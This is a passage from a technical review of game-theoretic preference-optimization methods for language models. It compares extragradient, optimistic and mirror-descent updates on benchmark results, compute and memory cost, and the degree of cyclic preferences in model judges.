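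On AlpacaEval 2.0, Zhang and colleagues report gains over INPO, the strongest baseline, of 7.5 points for Mistral and 4.4 points for Llama, or 21.2% and 9.9% in relative terms. An uncorrected win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the Mistral gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the evaluation. On Arena-Hard, INPO scored slightly higher with Llama. The paper gives one score per model, so readers can't tell how much results vary between training runs.

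ONPO beat the best baseline on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard at every step size η tested between about 67 and 200, so tuning the step size doesn't explain the Mistral result either. Training did little harm to Mistral's other abilities. Its average on six academic benchmarks rose from 54.6 to 55.4, although its score on the GSM8K math problems fell from 49.5 to 47.8.

It is less clear that optimism caused the gains. INPO penalizes divergence from the reference and ONPO doesn't, so ONPO can move further from its starting point. ONPO also fits the model twice to each round of comparisons. With exact fits, the policy it returns has moved by four payoff steps after three rounds and six after five, while plain mirror descent would have moved by three and five. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra step. Running mirror descent without a penalty and fitting its final policy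 once more to the last round of data would test this.

OMPO's small lead over MPO also suggests that the prediction term adds little in so few rounds, before a spiral has time to develop.

### Nash Mirror Prox and Nash Prox

The practical versions of Nash Mirror Prox and Nash Prox use a slowly moving anchor instead of a trial step, so these experiments provide little evidence about extragradient itself.

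In the 2025 experiment, Tiapkin and colleagues made about 467 updates with batches of 128 prompts and evaluated the models on 5,000 other prompts. Nash Mirror Prox won 87.2% of comparisons against its starting model, 64.0% against Nash-MD, 56.1% against online DPO and 52.9% against online IPO. Even the smallest of these leads exceeds the margin of error, which was about 1.2 points at three standard errors.

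The most informative comparison was between Nash Mirror Prox and the same method without the anchor, which lost 53.8% to 46.2%. Tiapkin and colleagues describe the anchor as the only difference between the two, but their search also selected different penalties. The version without an anchor had β = 0.001, while Nash Mirror Prox had β = 0.0001 and an anchor penalty ten times as large, for a total of 0.0011. The total penalties were almost equal, but most of the penalty in Nash Mirror Prox pulled towards a policy that changed during training. They also tried β = 0.0001 without an anchor, which did less well against the starting model. The anchor seems to have made a weak reference penalty usable, as the theory of proximal methods would suggest.

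However, the search covered 18 combinations of settings for Nash Mirror Prox and only six for online IPO, which gave Nash Mirror Prox more chances to get a high score by luck. The 9B model used to choose among the combinations was also the final judge.

The 2026 experiment replaced Nash Mirror Prox with Nash Prox and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-3-4B. It compared Nash Prox with online DPO and online IPO over about 2,505 updates, with batches of 32 prompts. EGPO was a baseline in the simulated games but not in the language-model runs. The hyperparameter search was again larger for the new method, Nash Prox, with 27 combinations compared with nine for each baseline.

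The 27B final judge had not been trained on the preference data behind the training judge, so the two were less likely to share mistakes than in 2025. It saw each pair of responses in both orders and changed its choice with the order in about 40% of comparisons. Tiapkin and colleagues left these out of the win rates, which makes differences between models look larger. If a model wins 60% of the remaining comparisons, counting the omitted ones as ties would reduce its win rate to 56%. Omitting them also reduces the amount of data. With one comparison for each of the roughly 4,220 validation prompts, their 99.9% confidence interval would extend about 3.9 points on either side of 50%.

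### Direct Nash Optimization and the role of the data

A replication of a related method shows how much other parts of training can matter. Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, has no look-ahead. Its theoretical version takes mirror-descent steps, and only the average of its policies converges to equilibrium. In each round of the practical version, the model generates several responses per prompt, and a stronger model rates these responses and a teacher's answer. The method then trains the model with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings clearly differ. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) and ran it for three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The experiments date from 2024.

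With GPT-4o as teacher, rater and final judge, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. GPT-4o may have inflated these gains by favouring models trained on its own answers and ratings. When larger open-weight models from the same families replaced GPT-4o as annotators, the gains shrank to 62% of their original size for Llama and 82% for Mistral.

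Scores against GPT-4o fell by 6 to 10 points when Tsai and colleagues removed the teacher's answers from the training data, stopped reusing pairs from earlier rounds, or accepted only pairs that the teacher's answer had won. Changing the number of responses per prompt from one to seven moved the score by at most 2.1 points. Each result comes from a single run.

The benchmarks are not directly comparable, but these data effects are about as large as ONPO's lead over INPO. A fair test of an update rule therefore has to use the same prompts, teacher answers and method of selecting pairs. Tsai and colleagues could not provide such a test for Direct Nash Optimization. They tuned only the learning rate for their versions of SPPO and online DPO, which ended up worse than the starting model, and they draw no conclusions about those methods.

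High benchmark scores also don't require a method designed to find an equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues note that SimPO, which trains on preference pairs without formulating a game, brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization is a form of repeated DPO, and repeated DPO did not converge in Liu and colleagues' three-response game.

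### Win rates and distance from equilibrium

These win rates give only a lower bound on a policy's duality gap. If a rival wins a share w of comparisons with the policy, the gap is at least 2w − 1. EGPO's highest win rate against a mirror-descent checkpoint was 57.9%, so that checkpoint's gap in the original game was at least about 0.16, ignoring sampling error. For Magnetic Preference Optimization, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.06. It gives no information about EGPO's gap because no rival beat EGPO, which could still lose badly to a policy that wasn't tested.

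On Arena-Hard, ONPO's Llama model won 36.4% of comparisons with the baseline's answers. If that score is read as a plain win rate, the model's gap in the game defined by GPT-4's preferences was at least about 0.27. But the baseline may give answers that an 8B model can't produce, and then no update rule could close the whole gap.

The results also contain little evidence of the cycles that motivate these methods. Zhou and colleagues describe their judge as non-transitive because Magnetic Preference Optimization beat Nash-MD directly but beat the reference by a smaller margin than Nash-MD did. This is not a cycle, since both methods beat the reference. All their models can be ranked so that each beats every model below it: EGPO, Magnetic Preference Optimization, Nash-MD, mirror descent, online IPO, the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD and the reference. The 2025 results of Tiapkin and colleagues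 also fit a single ranking. Cycles could still exist among individual responses, because comparing whole models averages over many prompts and can hide them.

A more direct test would freeze the final model and train a new opponent to beat it, using the same preference model as the judge. The opponent's win rate would give a lower bound on the duality gap that doesn't depend on which rivals were in the study. Repeating this for several checkpoints could also reveal an outward spiral, because later checkpoints would then be easier to exploit.

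## What the extra step costs and when it pays

An extragradient update uses two payoff gradients, one more than mirror descent. In language-model training, each gradient requires new responses, new judgements and another pass through the network. If that doubles the computation per update, the extra gradient saves computation overall only when it cuts the number of updates by more than half. Whether it does depends on how strongly preferences cycle and on the penalty weight β.

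### What one update uses

The table counts the computation each of the four kinds of update needs when all of them use EGPO's loss. For each prompt, one gradient requires two responses whose probabilities the update adjusts and a third, the opponent, drawn from the policy. The judge compares each of the first two responses with the opponent, and a backward pass through the network then computes the gradient.

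| Per prompt and update | Mirror descent | Extragradient | Optimistic update | Averaged anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge comparisons | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Backward passes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra stored state | None | Starting weights and optimizer state | Previous gradient | Anchor weights |

Extragradient could generate two fewer responses per update by using the same pair in both halves. It would still need a new opponent response from the trial policy and two new comparisons, because the second gradient depends on margins against that policy. Reusing the pair also links the sampling errors of the two halves, while EGPO's theorem assumes that the second half's errors average to zero whatever the trial policy is.

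The count for the optimistic update assumes that the developer stores the previous gradient. The developer can instead store the previous responses and judgements and recompute the gradient from them, which takes a second backward pass but no new responses. Chen and colleagues implemented the update with two loss gradients per step, only one of which involves a new opponent.

An averaged anchor needs one extra forward pass, because the loss includes the anchor's probabilities. Nash Prox uses such an anchor but draws its pairs from the policy, so it needs only two responses and one comparison, which is less than the table suggests. Online IPO also needs only two responses and one comparison.

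### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

Training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model with the Adam optimizer takes 112 GB in a common mixed-precision setup, not counting the intermediate values of each pass. For each parameter, the working weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and a more precise copy of the weight and Adam's two running averages take another 12 bytes in total. A frozen reference model adds 14 GB.

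Extragradient has to return to its starting point after the trial step. If the trial step uses Adam, it changes Adam's running averages as well as the weights, so the developer has to save both, which takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 GB. A stored gradient or an anchor takes 28 GB at 4 bytes per parameter. Storing the anchor at 2 bytes per parameter would be risky because rounding could erase its small updates.

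Low-rank adapters reduce these amounts. The developer freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. The width of these matrices is called the rank. In a 7-billion-parameter model with the Llama architecture, adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices have about 40 million parameters at rank 16 and 640 million at rank 256.

| Extra memory compared with mirror descent | All weights | Adapters, rank 16 | Adapters, rank 256 |
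|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient | 84 GB | 0.5 GB | 7.7 GB |
| Optimistic update | 28 GB | 0.2 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Averaged anchor | 28 GB | 0.2 GB | 2.6 GB |

Tiapkin and colleagues used rank-16 adapters for Nash Prox, and Zhou and colleagues used rank-256 adapters for EGPO. If training starts from the reference policy, adapters remove the need for a separate reference model, because switching them off restores the reference policy.

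Even the 84 GB need not slow training much, because the developer can keep it in CPU memory and copy it back when needed. A fast link between a GPU and its host can carry roughly 50 GB per second, so the copy takes about 1.7 seconds in each direction. Splitting the state across eight GPUs with separate links would reduce that to about 0.2 seconds.

### Generation takes most of the time

*Skip What You Can Predict* (Swapnil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time extra backward passes add. Its method, PrePO, is for reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems. PrePO takes two trial steps on one batch of responses and extrapolates to where five steps would lead. It then moves halfway to that point and takes a real step from there, using the saved optimizer state.

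A PrePO update needs three backward passes, while the standard method, GRPO, needs one. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, a PrePO update took only about 1.5 times as long as a GRPO update, including the time to move the saved weights and optimizer state to and from CPU memory. The two extra passes added half the time of a GRPO update, so one pass accounts for about a quarter of that time. Generating responses takes most of the rest.

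If preference training divides its time in the same way, the updates compare roughly as follows:

| Update | Time relative to mirror descent |
|---|---|
| Extragradient with new responses throughout | 2 |
| Extragradient with the same pair in both halves | 1.5 |
| Optimistic, recomputing the previous gradient | 1.25 |
| Optimistic, storing the previous gradient | 1 |
| Averaged anchor | 1.1 |

The share of time spent on backward passes depends on response length. Swapnil and colleagues allowed up to 3,072 tokens per response, whereas EGPO's experiments allowed up to 64. Shorter responses increase that share, so recomputing an old gradient adds relatively more time. Extragradient with new responses still takes about twice as long as a single update, because it repeats every part of the update.

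PrePO's other experiments confirm that its extra step adds relatively little time only when generating responses is slow. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from existing answers and generates nothing, a PrePO update took about three times as long as a plain one. In distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one and generates one response per prompt, it took 2.4 to 3 times as long. For the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, PrePO needed roughly half as many distillation steps to match the baseline's best score but took more time overall.

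In the mathematics experiments, PrePO matched GRPO's best score with 20–31% of the steps and 30–47% of the time. These results don't show that extragradient would be equally efficient, because PrePO takes all three gradients on the same responses and rewards, while extragradient needs responses from the trial policy and judgements of them.

PrePO's extrapolation would not replace the look-ahead in a preference game either. With K = 5, it moves the policy about as far as 3.5 ordinary steps. If all of this movement used margins against the old policy, it would amount to one large mirror descent step. In Game 1 at η = 0.5, each such step would increase the distance from equilibrium by about 12%, compared with 3.7% over 3.5 ordinary steps. Extrapolating along a fixed objective speeds up progress when the direction is right, but in a cycle the direction has to change as the opponent changes.

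### Reported run times

Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO and Nash-MD out of their 2026 language-model experiments because they estimated that each would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

They attribute EGPO's slowness to its reference code, which repeatedly moves the optimizer state out of GPU memory and reloads it. This is a fault of the implementation, because the saved state should take less than 1 GB with rank-16 adapters on their 4-billion-parameter model. A better implementation would still be slower than online IPO, because EGPO needs three times as many responses, four times as many comparisons and twice as many backward passes per prompt. If generating responses takes most of the time, EGPO should take about three times as long.

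Nash-MD's slowness has more to do with the method itself. Its opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, so even an approximate sampler has to run both models for every token and combine their probabilities. Koriyama and Liang describe exact sampling from such mixtures as challenging. Better code could speed this up, but generation would still require running a second model.

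Chen and colleagues compared run times in small simulated games. SPPO, Magnetic Preference Optimization and ONPO, which approximate each update with an inner loop of ten gradient steps, took 3 to 10 times as long as mirror descent, EGPO and the optimistic update. None of the three slower methods converged in these games, even after an extensive search over settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that ten steps were too few, but more steps would have made them even slower.

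These ratios probably overstate the slowdown for language models. The simulations generated no text, so gradient steps made up most of the work. If all ten inner steps reuse one batch and a backward pass takes a quarter of the time of a plain update, the update takes about 3.25 times as long as a plain one. ONPO, which fits two policies per round, would take about 5.75 times as long with ten steps for each.

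### Games 1 and 2 at equal cost

The two running examples show when fewer updates make up for the extra gradient. The table gives the number of gradient evaluations needed to reduce the distance a hundredfold near the equilibrium of Game 1, with a uniform reference. This is a stricter target than a hundredfold reduction in KL divergence, which requires only a tenfold reduction in distance.

| β | Mirror descent, best fixed step | Extragradient, η = 0.5 | Optimistic update, η = 0.5 |
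|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 147 | 73 |
| 0.01 | 7,700 | 600 | 290 |
| 0.001 | 768,000 | 850 | 410 |

At β = 0.01, extragradient needs about one-thirteenth as many gradients as mirror descent, even with a step size well below the best one. At β = 0.1, it needs almost twice as many, because the penalty is strong enough for mirror descent to take large steps and η = 0.5 is too small for extragradient.

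A short calculation gives the break-even point when both methods use the same small step size. In Game 1, a mirror-descent step reduces the squared distance by a fraction of about 2ηβ − η²/12. An extragradient step reduces it by about 2ηβ + η²/12 but uses two gradients. Extragradient therefore makes more progress per gradient only if

β < η/8.

At η = 0.5, this means β below about 0.06. If mirror descent uses its best step and extragradient uses 1/(β + 1/2), the largest step the general argument allows, the break-even β rises to about 0.25.

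In their EGPO simulations, Zhou and colleagues used step sizes of at most 2β, far below the 8β at which extragradient would start to outperform mirror descent per gradient in Game 1. If their random games followed the same rule as Game 1, mirror descent made more progress per gradient at every β they tested, although EGPO made more progress per update.

Small steps also weaken the outward spiral. Without a penalty, the distance from equilibrium in Game 1 grows by about 57% per lap at η = 0.5, 10% at η = 0.1 and 1% at η = 0.01. Each lap also takes more steps when the steps are smaller, so a run may end before the drift matters. Small steps don't bring the policy to the equilibrium, but they leave less drift for a look-ahead to correct in a short run.

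In Game 2, the second gradient doesn't change the result. Response a's margin exceeds b's by 0.1 against every policy, so the gradient at the trial policy differs from the original one only by a constant added to both logits. That constant doesn't change the policy, so extragradient ends exactly where mirror descent does. With β = 0.01 and η = 0.5, reducing the error in the log-odds a hundredfold takes about 920 gradients with mirror descent and about 1,840 with extragradient.

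Mirror descent can do much better in this game by taking larger steps. With η = 1/β, it reaches the regularized equilibrium after one gradient evaluation, because the difference between the margins doesn't depend on the opponent. In Game 1, a step this large would move the policy past the equilibrium when β is small.

The optimistic update avoids most of this trade-off. In Game 2, its forecast is exact from the second step on, so it makes the same progress as mirror descent with the same number of gradients. In Game 1, it beats mirror descent at the same small step size for every β. With exact gradients, a developer who can store the previous gradient therefore has little reason to use extragradient, except at step sizes where the optimistic update diverges.

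### How much cycling makes a look-ahead worthwhile

Most preference games lie between these two examples. Koriyama and Liang's measure c is the largest error left when scores approximate the margins. It is 0 in Game 2 and 1/2 in Game 1.

The second gradient has an effect only through this remaining error, because the score-based part of the margins shifts every logit equally when the opponent changes from π to π½. Apart from that shift, the second gradient changes each logit by at most ηc times the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. If c is zero, extragradient produces the same policies as mirror descent but computes twice as many gradients.

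Koriyama and Liang also prove that a method without a look-ahead converges when c is below β. At each step, the policy becomes the best response to its current version in the regularized game, which is mirror descent with η = 1/β. (They divide payoffs by β, so they require c computed on the scaled payoffs to be below 1.) Each step uses one gradient and multiplies the total variation distance from equilibrium (half the sum of absolute differences in probabilities) by at most c/β.

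The Bradley–Terry example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 had c = 0.027. At β = 0.1, each gradient is guaranteed to multiply the distance by at most c/β = 0.27, so four gradients are enough to reduce it a hundredfold. At β = 0.01, c/β is 2.7, so this guarantee no longer applies.

Koriyama and Liang show that when c is much smaller than β, the first step from the reference gives nearly the same policy as ordinary reward training, with each response's average margin against the reference as its reward. The second step adds the main correction for cycles, and later steps add only smaller terms. They conclude that when each round is expensive, two rounds may be enough to get most of the benefit.

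Stronger cycles make the look-ahead useful at larger values of β. The three annotators from the first section form a weaker cycle, in which each preference wins by two votes to one. Their margins are 1/6, a third of those in Game 1, and c is also 1/6. Dividing all margins by three also divides the break-even β by three for well-chosen step sizes, from 0.25 to about 0.08. In both games, extragradient is worth the extra step when β is below about half of c. This rule holds exactly only for cycles of this shape, but it gives a rough idea of how small β has to be.

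Although nobody can calculate c exactly for a language model, Koriyama and Liang offer a simpler quantity that bounds it, the triangle defect. For any three responses, add the margins around the loop:

A(x, y) + A(y, z) + A(z, x).

The triangle defect is the largest absolute value of this sum over all triples, and c lies between a third of the defect and the full defect. The sum is 3/2 in Game 1 and 1/2 for the three annotators.

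A preference model that outputs probabilities gives this sum with three queries, so a developer can check thousands of triples before choosing an update. Each triple gives a lower bound on the preference model's c. With human judgements, the developer must estimate each margin from repeated comparisons. At 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error of the sum is up to 0.087, so the largest value among many triples may be mostly noise.

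### How cyclic are real preferences?

Evidence that people's preferences can cycle is older than language models. Chen and colleagues cite a 1954 study by Kenneth May on the preferences of groups, and Tiapkin and colleagues also cite Amos Tversky's 1969 study of intransitive judgements. We can't infer from either study how often annotators produce cycles when they compare chatbot answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

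Researchers have directly measured how often the preferences of language-model judges form cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses three models' answers to each instruction and calculates the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences are intransitive. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews such work and concludes that intransitivity is common, varies between models and tasks, and is worse for weaker judges. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4 shows significant intransitivity, and an earlier attempt to reduce it with six prompt templates had limited success.

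*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that only 2.0% of triples were intransitive in a set of labels from GPT-4o, a strong judge. The labels came from averaging over the judge's distribution of possible ratings. Choosing at random between the two responses in every pair would make 25% of triples intransitive. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker judge, was less consistent. Asking judges to reason before ranking a pair made their choices more accurate but also more often intransitive.

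For strong judges, these results suggest a game closer to Game 2 than to Game 1. But the share of intransitive triples doesn't measure c. If a judge is indifferent between three responses and picks winners at random, a quarter of its triples will be cycles, even though every margin is zero and c is too. Preferences without cycles can also have a positive c, as in the Bradley–Terry example.

The effect of cycles also depends on which responses form them. A cycle among poor responses hardly affects training once the policy has stopped producing those responses. Cycles among the best responses determine the equilibrium, and they could be more common because the best responses often differ more in style than in quality. A random sample of triples may contain few of these cycles, so a developer could get a more relevant estimate by calculating the loop sums for responses from a late checkpoint.

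A single model judge may also miss cycles that arise from disagreement between people. A judge that imitates one of the three annotators would show no cycle, while a preference model trained on all three could learn the 2-to-1 majorities and reproduce the cycle.

When a developer trains against a model judge, only cycles in the judge's preferences affect training, whatever causes them. EGPO's experiments used a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter judge, and weak judges like this are more likely to have cyclic preferences. These cycles give the look-ahead step more to correct, but some of them are probably the judge's mistakes. Extragradient would then reach the equilibrium of the judge's game faster without necessarily producing responses that people prefer.
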